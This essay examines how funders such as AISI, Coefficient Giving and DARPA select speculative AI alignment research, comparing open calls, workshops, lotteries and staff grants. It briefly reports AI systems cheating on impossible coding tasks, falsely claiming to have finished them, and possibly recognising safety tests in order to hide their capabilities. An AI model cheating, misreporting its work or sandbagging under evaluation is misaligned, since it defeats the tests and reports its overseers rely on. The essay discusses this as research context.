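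The Alignment Project's sponsors did much of what mentors do at a sandpit, but they were not judges, so applicants could reject their advice without offending a judge. At the 2016 lab on the origin of life, the mentors became the judges, which created a conflict. The applicants whom sponsors helped also had a good chance of winning, since AISI funded 59% of the shortlist, while UKRI funded 21% of the full applications in its pilot's first round.

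AISI announced the winners on 20 February 2026, less than seven months after launching the open call. It had planned to decide in November, but even with the delay, the call took about as long as UKRI's metascience sandpit was meant to take.

### How the criteria treat speculative work

AISI assessed first-stage applications on five criteria: whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. A feasible project needed clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, an innovative one had to go beyond incremental improvements, and an actionable one needed tangible outputs. AISI looked for teams with a track record.

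Speculative work is likely to lose marks on feasibility, actionability and team. Suppose reviewers score each criterion out of ten and weight them equally. A researcher with a new mathematical theory of AI goals might get 9 for relevance and 10 for innovation, but 4 for feasibility, 4 for actionability and 6 for the team. The total of 33 is lower than the 35 for a sensible experiment that scores 7 on everything. AISI's funding partners could also score full applications by their own criteria, so one enthusiastic partner may have been able to get a proposal like this funded, but only if it had already been shortlisted.

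The terms of the grants also favoured established institutions. The guidance required applicants to name a registered organisation, and AISI normally paid monthly in arrears. Researchers who have left their jobs to test an unusual idea may not be able to wait for the money as a university can. At the end of a project, AISI reviews a final report to check whether the project has met all its agreed outcomes, which gives researchers a reason to promise outcomes they are sure to achieve.

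The call did attract people from other fields. AISI grouped its research questions by discipline, so that an economist could go straight to the economics questions, and told applicants they did not need prior knowledge of alignment. AISI chose to describe three projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one that applies the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. In the third, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

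These unusual ideas from very eminent people show that an open call can bring senior outsiders into alignment research without a residential workshop, but not how an unknown researcher with an equally odd proposal would have fared. The applicants came from 42 countries and the winners from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some narrowing was inevitable with only 60 awards, and without the number of applications from each country, nobody can tell whether the narrowing was greater than the quality of the proposals would explain.

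When AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, it had written on its programme page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The change matters most to outsiders. For example, a mathematician who heard about the first round in February and spent the spring reading about alignment could not then have applied for a second.

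AISI has also run smaller calls. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000 and typically gave shortlisted applicants two weeks with a sponsor (AISI, *Grants*). An earlier scheme funded 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks.

### Coefficient Giving's 2025 call

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, issued a larger call. It covered more subjects and led to much more spending than earlier calls, such as OpenAI's $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023.

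Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which staff expected to answer within two weeks. If staff were interested, they asked for more detail and arranged a call. They planned to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and described the exercise as partly an experiment to gauge demand.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas. The staff marked eight as favourites, most of which involve experiments on current models, such as looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. Proposals had to meet a higher standard in three areas: conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, and new kinds of language model that are easier to understand.

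Coefficient Giving put daggers on much of what counts as speculative alignment research, and advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid the ones with daggers. Someone with one safe idea and one strange idea therefore had good reason to submit the safe one. The call still allowed some theory. A mathematical theory of which goals an AI system learns in training would have fitted an area with neither a star nor a dagger.

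A higher bar could be reasonable, because most grand new plans for alignment are probably wrong and a bad one can take up years of work. But Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". If it set the higher bar because its evaluators were unfamiliar with those areas, the call had the same weakness as a panel of specialists, except that applicants could see it in advance.

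Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the call helped raise the organisation's spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants, averaging less than $785,000 each. These totals include grants made outside the call, but they show that the funder found far more work worth funding than the planned $40 million would have covered.

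Some newer calls offer researchers resources other than cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the AI company's model-training service, for safety research on models anyone can download. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, combined grants with computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and gave priority to people who would work there in person. Strangers who share an office for months have much more time to find a common problem than they would at a week-long workshop, but nobody assigns them to talk to one another.

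### When staff ask for the proposals

Coefficient Giving's staff help shape proposals as well as choose among them. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) describes spending most of his time as a grantmaker on getting better proposals by writing calls, suggesting topics to researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious.

In one case, Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to cover an experiment's computing costs. After several conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave them $1 million to attempt a larger project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. Gross and Agrawal later founded a company, Theorem. Both say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

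That is unusually good evidence that a single grant changed what its recipients did, because they say what they would have done without it. But Mendel chose the example for a post recruiting new grantmakers, and the success he reports is that the company raised money at a high valuation, which doesn't show that the research made AI safer.

This way of working takes a lot of staff time. Late in 2025 the technical team had only three grant investigators. If they had handled all 200 of that year's grants, each would have completed more than one a week. The subjects that get funded also depend heavily on who works there. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote in the comments that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

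Another commenter on the post complained that most of the organisation's grantmakers lack a detailed understanding of what makes alignment hard. The commenter had suggested about ten people who have it, but many of them did not want to give up research. They preferred regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to award as they see fit alongside their own jobs. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, already works this way. Regranting would bring in expertise that the staff lack, but the regrantors would often know the applicants personally.

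Researchers also disagree about which ambitious work deserved support. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding in AI safety reward people for avoiding ambitious problems. Another researcher, posting as Buck, replied that he was glad some people had pursued ambitious theory, but that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks had probably been bad for the field overall because of what the people working on them could have done instead. A funder who picks one expert to judge speculative work is therefore also taking a side in this disagreement.

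### Several recommenders, one pot of money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, deals with this disagreement by recruiting several temporary recommenders. Each one estimates how valuable the first and later dollars would be to each applicant organisation, and software combines the estimates. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. This resembles a golden ticket, except that a recommender can express strong or weak support for many applicants instead of rescuing one.

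The fund came up in a debate about how much expertise grantmaking needs. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of Coefficient Giving's staff warned that a shortage of grantmakers would leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter who has served as a temporary recommender found this puzzling, because recommenders at the fund investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if such quick judgements work, Coefficient Giving could make them too, and if they don't, the fund should stop.

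The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who replied said that organisations that seem to need money may want a wider range of funders, or may be good but not quite good enough. The grantmaker also said that nearly all of the fund's grants come from answering applications. Working out what is missing, designing a project to supply it and recruiting a founder take far more time and knowledge.

The reply explains why Coefficient Giving needs more staff, but it doesn't address whether the organisation's slower investigations lead to better grants than the fund's quick ones. Both have funded many of the same organisations, so a comparison would have to focus on applicants that only one of them funded.

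### From open calls to recruiting founders

In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed a second *Request for Proposals*, on AI governance, so that staff could spend more time identifying and filling gaps. According to the post on the shortage of grantmakers, it did so because no good applications had arrived for some important gaps. If that is right, the problem was a lack of proposals, which better reviewing would not have fixed.

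This supports sandpits, which exist to create proposals, less than it seems to. The post's examples of what was missing include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. The staff already had these ideas and needed people to carry them out. A sandpit for inventing new ideas would not have met that need, although an event introducing potential founders to each other might have.

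Coefficient Giving has since expanded quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff took 12 days from their first conversation with founder Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

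Speed helps in a field that changes every month, but it leaves less time to hear from someone who disagrees. A second person from the same office may also share the first one's assumptions.

The biggest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving spent on all its technical safety grants in 2025. An organisation of that size will run many projects, but they will share a leader and probably some basic assumptions, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together than 200 separate grants would be. But some research needs a large team with years of assured funding, which no number of one-year grants can provide.

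In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety organisations. Funding starts at $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months and can rise above $200 million. Promising candidates send a proposal and then have a short meeting with staff. Coefficient Giving also promises talent scouts, a reward for referring successful founders, and pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

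Tailwind has dropped some courtesies of an ordinary call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff do not expect to answer every submission, and software will automatically reject any that appear to be written by AI. Like NIH's ban on AI-written applications, automatic rejection could penalise people who used AI only to correct their English. Scouts and referrals avoid that problem, but they mainly find people already known to someone in the network.

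### Workshops on trustworthy AI

DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closer to a sandpit with AI Forward, two workshops held in the summer of 2023 to find new directions for research on trustworthy AI. Knowinnovation, a company that helped design the original sandpit, ran them. About 200 people from companies, universities and government took part, 100 in each workshop, the most Knowinnovation thought it could manage at once.

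DARPA asked applicants about their expertise and which ideas they considered most important. A panel of government AI experts then looked for people who could create new ideas. DARPA did not allow spectators, because it had found that they make participants lose interest.

In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), the responsible director, Kathleen Fisher, describes the process. Participants wrote ideas on sticky notes in answer to prompts that began "Wouldn't it be great if", and the organisers grouped similar ones. Small groups then explored what would make an idea possible or impossible, with some people assigned to find weaknesses. Over a couple of days, participants reduced about 800 ideas to 35 and presented their proposals in three-page papers and ten-minute videos.

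Alignment was among the most popular themes. Participants wanted AI systems that recognise what people intend, and formal ways of describing intent. They also suggested slowing users down so that they think about an AI system's answers instead of trusting its confident tone.

DARPA used the papers from AI Forward to help choose topics for a later series of funding opportunities, rather than ending the event with grants to the teams as a sandpit does. It had planned two opportunities and was on track to launch three by October 2023. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, research funded this way starts within three months of the announcement, and researchers then have 18 months to establish whether a concept is feasible.

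In effect, DARPA used a workshop to write its calls. Nobody could win a grant that week, which had the same advantages and drawbacks as it did at the Keck conferences. A group that came up with an idea might also later see someone else get the money for it.

Fisher called the format "wildly successful" before any of the resulting research could have produced results. The groups cut 800 ideas to 35, which shows that they were willing to discard ideas but not that they kept the right ones. It is also unclear how many of the three topics DARPA would have chosen without the workshops, since its programme managers talk to researchers all the time.

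DARPA has since returned to the subject in *AI Forge* (2026), which announced a joint programme with NSF on problems that companies neglect because the work has no immediate commercial use. NSF says it aims for AI that is more reliable and easier for its operators to understand. The agencies began with a report and a request for information, which asks outsiders for written suggestions before there is any money to apply for.

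### Camps and incubators

Some programmes put people together for months instead of days. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, forms teams of volunteers around project leaders. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, which estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Arb tried to estimate what would have happened without the camp, which few alignment programmes do. But the estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts and does not measure how good or original the new researchers' work was.

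Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried more directly to produce new ideas. In 2022 its Refine programme supported five people for three months while they developed unusual approaches to alignment. Conjecture did not run a second cohort, but five people are too few to show that the method doesn't work. If each had a 10% chance of finding a valuable new approach, there would be a 59% chance that none did.

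The best-known programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), trains new researchers under experienced mentors. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, the first grant was $250,000 in 2019, when what became MATS was a side project for some people connected with Stanford. MATS's first cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety.

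Much of that figure may be a selection effect, because MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants. A much better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. The letter's author, whose wife works at MATS, cites the program as an early bet that paid off. He had a decade of grants to choose from, so this example is weak evidence of how often such bets succeed.

Newer incubators focus on founders. *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes one that helps people with technical and organisational skills form teams to start research organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* pays individuals or teams of up to three for six months to two years while they study a problem and develop a plan. Coefficient Giving tries to match their current salaries but doesn't promise to fund the plan. The first cohort will work on AI security problems, such as preventing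 the theft of advanced models.

A year is long enough to read the literature, try a calculation and abandon a bad idea, while a sandpit team has only two days. But a year costs far more per person than a workshop. If salary and expenses came to $200,000 a year, a cohort of 20 would cost $4 million before anyone received a project grant.

### What the programmes have published

Most of what alignment funders have published describes applications, grants and people. There is very little about whether the research was any good.

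| Programme | Numbers published | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | More than 800 applications, 101 shortlisted, 60 funded | AISI requires final reports, but most projects are probably unfinished |
| Coefficient Giving's technical grants, 2025 | $157 million, more than 200 grants | Examples chosen by staff |
| AI Forward | About 200 participants, 800 ideas reduced to 35 | Three funding opportunities planned |
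| AI Safety Camp | Estimated cost per new researcher | Estimated share of participants who joined the field because of it |
| MATS | 4% to 7% of applicants admitted | Share of alumni working in AI safety |

The Alignment Project is too recent to provide much more evidence. A one-year project that began when AISI announced the awards would finish in February 2027, and a two-year one in February 2028. AISI will then have 60 final reports, which could be very useful if it publishes them, including those on failed projects.

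Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff say they have learned from how those grants turned out. Mendel writes that the team thought the impact of each dollar stayed about the same as it roughly tripled its grants. That would be surprising, because a funder who triples its spending would normally expect to fund weaker projects as it goes further down the list. The team may have been missing many excellent projects for lack of staff. But the claim about impact is the staff's opinion of their own choices, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing how they rated projects before and after the increase.

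Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, makes it easier to see who has funded what. But it leaves out the proposals that funders rejected, which an evaluator would need to judge whether the funders chose well.

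## Choosing a method for speculative alignment research

Most of the evidence on workshops, panels and lotteries comes from medicine, engineering and the natural sciences. Speculative alignment research has fewer people who can judge it and much less agreement about what counts as success, so a funder can't simply copy whichever method did best in those fields.

### How alignment differs from other fields

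MacKinlay and Riedel write in *An alignment journal coming soon* that some kinds of work lack a suitable pool of reviewers. They are starting a journal for foundational alignment research and plan to pay for reviews, but they hesitate over the most speculative work. When a commenter asked about unsettled philosophical papers, one of the organisers replied that a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal.

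Many potential reviewers have ties to AI companies. All four of the journal's first advisers have worked at or with OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for papers on AI safety and reliability up to March 2025 than any of six leading US universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular. Still, the six universities had published about twice as many safety and reliability papers as the five companies in the Strauss study, so a funder could look for independent reviewers there.

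A sandpit makes the shortage of reviewers worse, because its director and mentors usually cannot receive any of the money. Excluding six experts hardly matters in chemistry, but six could be a good share of the people able to develop a theory of AI goals. An open call can instead have a mathematician check whether the mathematics is sound and new, and an alignment researcher judge only whether the result would matter.

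People also disagree about what alignment research is for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims: making AI do its tasks reliably, preventing harm to society, and preventing AI systems from taking over. Work that serves one aim can hinder another. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors reduces misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it makes a dangerous system more competent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), as its title indicates, rejects the whole enterprise.

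Even researchers who share an aim can't easily tell whether they are making progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely test a very capable AI system by putting it in a position to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and reasonable experts may disagree about what it shows.

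Jha and colleagues recommend separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. A funder could also give several people with different views a budget each, or draw lots among proposals that at least one of them strongly supports. A workshop is a poor way to settle disagreement about the aim of the research, because participants could still be arguing about it midway through unless the call says which aim the funder is paying for.

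The best reason to hold a workshop is to help researchers who are new to alignment. A mathematician or cognitive scientist may have a useful technique but not know which obvious ideas have already failed, and an alignment researcher can quickly tell them in person. There are cheaper ways to help, though, such as sorting research questions by discipline, as AISI's *Our priority research areas* does. AISI also offers grantees an expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project.

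Some alignment ideas might speed up AI capabilities. Giving a model a better understanding of its own situation could prevent ordinary mistakes, but it could also help the model recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. At a workshop, 25 people from different employers would hear such an idea within hours. A lottery would not screen out harmful projects. When staff choose projects, they can take confidential advice first, which is an advantage for ideas like these. A funder using any other method should have two people check for this danger before it draws lots or invites anyone to present an idea to a group.

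Staff decisions are also the fastest. A sandpit or an open call can easily take seven months, and a lottery at the end of a normal review saves little time. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

AI agents can write code, run experiments and attempt proofs, which has made some ideas very quick and cheap to try. A researcher may be able to test an idea in less time than three reviewers would take to discuss it. This favours an open call that makes many small grants. It also makes a workshop's crowded timetable less of a problem, because a team can set agents to work overnight and look at the results in the morning.

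The savings are smallest for ideas that nobody can check easily. An agent can run an experiment, but someone still has to decide what the result implies about a much more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which one 2026 model tried to cheat 45% of the time and another falsely claimed, in 29% of samples, to have finished. They also warn that training AI on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. A funder should therefore budget for checking results as well as producing them.

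### Finding out what is in short supply

Before choosing a method, the funder should find out why the research it wants isn't happening. It can do this in about a month by rereading rejected proposals and interviewing researchers.

To test whether a panel is rejecting good unusual proposals, the funder could take 30 unusual and 30 ordinary proposals that the panel turned down and have three new readers spend half an hour on each, which would take 90 hours in total. Some rejected proposals will look good the second time because reviewers are inconsistent, so the funder should compare the two groups. If the readers would fund 12 of the unusual proposals and three of the ordinary ones, the panel was probably prejudiced against unusual work, and the funder should change who judges it. If they would fund about seven of each, the problem is inconsistency, and the funder should add reviewers or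 use a lottery for proposals near the funding line. The readers should come from outside the panel's school of thought, or they may repeat its mistakes.

**The right people have never met.** Co-authorship patterns can hint at this. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences to compare researchers in AI safety, who concentrate on controlling advanced systems, with those in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as bias. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups.

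The divide is less stark than it sounds. If the study's authors were paired at random, between 38% and 51% of collaborations would fall within one group, depending on how one counts authors who work on both subjects. About half of the authors with at least two papers work on both. More importantly, people who don't publish together may have met and disagreed. Jha and colleagues think it is premature to try to unify the two fields, because the fields' aims can conflict.

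To decide whether to run a workshop, the funder could interview 30 researchers about which project they would most like to attempt, what expertise they lack, and who could supply it. If many can describe the missing expertise but cannot name a person who has it, a workshop is worth trying. If they name someone but explain why that person's whole approach is wrong, a week together probably won't help.

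If researchers can already name their partners and describe a plan, but need a salary, computing or a break from teaching, the funder should pay for that. Neither a workshop nor a new selection rule will help them, and a workshop would take a week from people who are already short of time.

A grant round that leaves many approved proposals unfunded is a clear sign of this shortage. In the first round of grantmaking.ai, an initiative hosted by Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million budget covered only 33. At the same average grant, the other 58 would have cost about $1.8 million. Large funders can easily neglect grants this small. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grants of $5,000 to $50,000 as often hard for them to evaluate cost-effectively.

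The same field can have different shortages for different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving complained that some gaps had attracted no good applications, while a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use. Both could be right, since Coefficient Giving was talking about organisations that do not exist yet and the commenter about existing ones. A funder of speculative research should interview people who do it rather than rely on a general impression of AI safety.

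### The best case against workshops

Researchers in a small field can mistake its current fashions for good judgement, and a workshop could make this worse. If the director, the mentors and most of the participants already share an outlook, the week may produce new teams that pursue familiar ideas.

Alignment research shows signs of following fashions. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events it traces in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Activity also became concentrated around a few organisations, with Anthropic the most connected. The falling share could reflect learning, because researchers now have capable models to experiment on. The number of events on foundations and strategy may even have risen, as it would have if the total grew more than elevenfold. But people who still do this work have good reason to fear that a workshop run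 by the field's leading figures would steer them towards experiments.

A workshop also takes a week of the best researchers' time, which is scarce. One commenter on the grantmaker post guessed that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, which a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought was too low. If 6% of the 1,400 do foundational work, that is about 84 people. A workshop with 15 of them as participants and five as mentors would occupy nearly a quarter of the group for a week, or about 0.5% of the group's work for the year. A single good project that would not otherwise have happened could easily justify that time.

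Fashion is therefore a more serious worry than time. An organiser can reduce its influence by giving at least half the places to people from outside alignment research, choosing mentors who disagree, and having everyone write down ideas before the first talk. If the organiser can't find such mentors, it would be better not to hold the workshop.

Alignment already has something close to a sandpit in BlueDot's Incubator Week, which brings people to San Francisco for five days, pays their expenses, and offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitch it backs. Manifund reports that the first 50 participants raised more than $10 million from other funders. As with the Keck grantees, later funding is weak evidence of the program's effect.

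### Dividing £10 million

Suppose the interviews reveal some of each shortage, and the funder has £10 million to spend over about three years and pays its own staff from a separate budget. One reasonable way to divide the money is below.

| Part | What it pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | 26 grants of £150,000, and £100,000 for reviewers | £4.0 million |
| Two workshops | £150,000 to run each one, and 16 seed grants of £25,000 | £0.7 million |
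| Staff-decided grants | 12 grants of £150,000 | £1.8 million |
| Follow-on money | About eight grants averaging £440,000 | £3.5 million |

In this example, 500 people send short outlines to the open call, and three readers each spend ten minutes on every outline. The funder then invites 80 full proposals, and three reviewers each spend four hours on every proposal. This comes to 1,210 hours, or about £97,000 at £80 an hour. The panel funds 16 clear favourites and picks the other ten winners at random from the next 20 proposals, which adds almost no cost.

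Each workshop has 25 participants and 12 mentors, facilitators and staff. Travel, food and accommodation cost £2,000 per person, or £74,000 in total. Fees cost £46,000 and the venue costs £30,000. These are guesses, and a workshop in San Francisco would cost more. Eight teams receive £25,000 each for a first test of their ideas.

Staff should use their grants to fill gaps in the rest of the portfolio. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that many alignment techniques may fail for the same reasons, so having several may give less protection than it seems to. For instance, if most open-call winners assume that good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations, staff could look for projects that would still be useful if that assumption were wrong.

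The funder holds back more than a third of the money because it will know much more after a year. If one in six of the £150,000 projects and one in eight of the seed projects then deserve a larger grant, there will be about eight to fund (38 / 6 + 16 / 8). If only four deserve one, the funder can double the size of each larger grant or run another open call, but it should not lower its standards to spend the money.

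The workshops are the most doubtful part of the plan. Much of their appeal comes from the small grants, which don't require a workshop. One workshop and its eight seed grants cost £350,000. If reviewing adds about £4,000 to the cost of each grant, the same money would pay for 12 seed grants of £25,000 through the open call.

Some of those 12 projects would have gone ahead without the funder. If half would have, the open call adds six projects. If all projects are equally valuable, the workshop matches that only if at least six of its eight teams would not have formed otherwise. If a project that joins two fields is worth twice as much as an ordinary one, three new teams are enough. If all 12 open-call projects needed the funder, the workshop cannot match them in number even if all eight of its teams are new.

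Most sandpit teams are probably new, but no trial has confirmed this, so the funder should run one workshop before committing to a second. Before the workshop, participants can list everyone they have worked with or planned to work with. A team would count as new only if none of its members had listed another member. The table shows how the division of funding would change, in millions of pounds.

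| | At least six new teams | Fewer than six new teams | Interviews show that people have already met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, larger grants | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Open call, seed grants | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Workshops | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Staff-decided grants | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Follow-on money | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only 7% of the budget depends on the answer. A funder with much stronger evidence that potential collaborators have not met could spend more on workshops, but it would soon run out of suitable participants. Four workshops a year would have 100 places to fill, and the fourth would mostly attract people who had missed the first three or had already met there.

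### Advice for governments

A government funder has to explain its choices to auditors, ministers and unsuccessful applicants. An open call with published criteria is the easiest method to defend, but the funder can also defend a random draw if it announces the rules in advance and records the result. When staff decide grants, the funder needs at least a written reason for each decision and a check for conflicts of interest.

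The bigger problem is that ordinary safeguards can discourage risky work. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that applications had to pass all five criteria, so one with a brilliant theory could fail for lack of a feasible plan. Recipients who could not complete a project might, after a review, lose their funding or be asked to return some of it, unless there were valid reasons. A government that wants high-risk research should state in the grant agreement that disproving the original idea is a valid reason. It could also drop the feasibility test for grants under £50,000, where the purpose is to find out whether the idea is feasible.

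Eligibility rules matter even more at a workshop than in an open call, because a government could invite 25 people and find at the end that its preferred team has nobody eligible to lead the project. AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which ruled out most PhD students. If the applicant changed university, the agreement ended. Businesses could be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years. The government should check eligibility before sending invitations, and arrange for a university or charity to hold grants for independent researchers. AISI already let them take part as collaborators.

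A department should normally pay a £25,000 seed grant in advance so that the team can start at once, although AISI would consider doing this only in exceptional cases. The department may also have to run a competitive tender for facilitators and a venue, which it should start well before it opens applications. If its money lapses at the end of the financial year, it will need permission to carry over the follow-on fund, or a partner that can hold it.

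Governments that share the cost with AI companies should say who influenced each funding decision. AISI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. AISI's guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Company money is useful, and company researchers may spot flaws that others miss. But an applicant whose theory implies that current models are unsafe to build deserves to know whether a company that builds them influenced the decision.

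### Advice for foundations

Foundations can pay individuals, support PhD students and make a grant within days. They should use this freedom for projects that a government would find hard to fund, such as six months' salary for someone without an employer. But foundations don't always act quickly. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, planned to announce the results of two AI safety calls in the summer of 2026 but had named no winners by 1 November.

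A foundation's freedom to choose whom it supports also makes that support less secure. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. Unconventional researchers need to know before they leave a job what could lead a foundation to withdraw a grant, so it should publish those grounds. It should also pay enough in advance to give them time to find other work.

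The main danger for foundations is that one organisation's taste will shape the whole field. Manifund's rough estimates of what 13 AI safety funders will give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He argues for having several large funders whose staff think independently. Lewars runs a business that advises donors, which he acknowledges is a conflict of interest, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

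A smaller foundation can therefore do the most good by disagreeing with Coefficient Giving. It could ask applicants which funders have rejected them and why, and count it in their favour if a funder rejected them because the work was outside its expertise. A large foundation can let more people make its grant decisions, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does by giving about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. This only helps if those people have different views, so the foundation should choose some from outside its usual circle.

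More independent funders also mean more chances for someone to back a harmful project. If ten funders each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Lewars recognises this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, and suggests that funders share their assessments. They should discuss possible harm but judge scientific merit independently. One enthusiastic supporter should be enough to fund a strange idea, unless anyone gives a credible warning that it is dangerous. The grant should then wait until someone has answered the warning.

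## Testing workshops against open calls

To test whether workshops yield better research than open calls, a funder would have to assign similar researchers at random to one or the other, then compare what they produce. Counting new teams after one workshop will not show whether their research is better than what an open call would have funded.

### From expressions of interest to a random draw

The funder would announce a topic and invite expressions of interest from people willing to take part in either a five-day sandpit or an open call. Applicants would describe their background, list their close collaborators and confirm that they are free for the sandpit week, but they would not propose a project. Staff would reject anyone unsuitable. If 50 people remain, a draw would send 25 to the sandpit and let the other 25 apply to the open call. Each group would compete for five grants of the same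 size on the same topic, with final proposals due on the same day.

Researchers have accepted draws like this before. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-day workshop that had more applicants than places in all six rounds from 2004 to 2014. The organisers removed unsuitable applications, grouped the rest by research field, and drew participants at random within each group. Four to 14 years later, the workshop had raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by an estimated 11 percentage points (95% interval about 0 to 22). The workshop offered mentoring, not project funding, but the same selection method would suit a sandpit.

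The random draw that assigns applicants to the sandpit or the open call has to come after screening. If staff already knew who was going to the sandpit, they might pick sociable people for it and people with long publication lists for the open call, which would create a selection effect. The draw also has to come before anyone develops a project, because a sandpit can't create an idea that someone already has. In the Harvard imaging experiment, 471 people described a medical problem before the organisers assigned them to rooms. That order suited a study of who teams up with whom, but in a trial of whether workshops produce better ideas, many people in both groups would carry on with what they had submitted.

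Both halves of the trial should run in the same months. AI tools are improving so quickly that projects started a year later might do better for that reason alone.

### Contact between the two groups

Alignment researchers talk to one another, so a sandpit participant may share a promising idea with a friend in the open call, and both groups may then propose it. Hemming and Taljaard (2023) explain in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that a treatment's effect looks smaller than it is when people in the comparison group also receive the treatment.

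In mental-health trials, about one in eight people in the comparison group typically received the treatment, according to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*. If one in eight open-call projects gained as much from the sandpit as the sandpit's own projects, a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations would be measured as 0.26, and the trial would need about 30% more projects to detect it. Reapplication causes a similar problem. Of the 163 economists who were not initially selected for the mentoring workshop, 28 got in later, so Ginther and colleagues based their estimates on the original draw.

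The funder could ask sandpit participants to keep their ideas private until the deadline, and bar people from joining a team in the other group before then. It should assign close collaborators to the same group. Assigning whole universities would further reduce contact between the groups, but Hemming and Taljaard warn that this often increases the required sample size more than the contact would.

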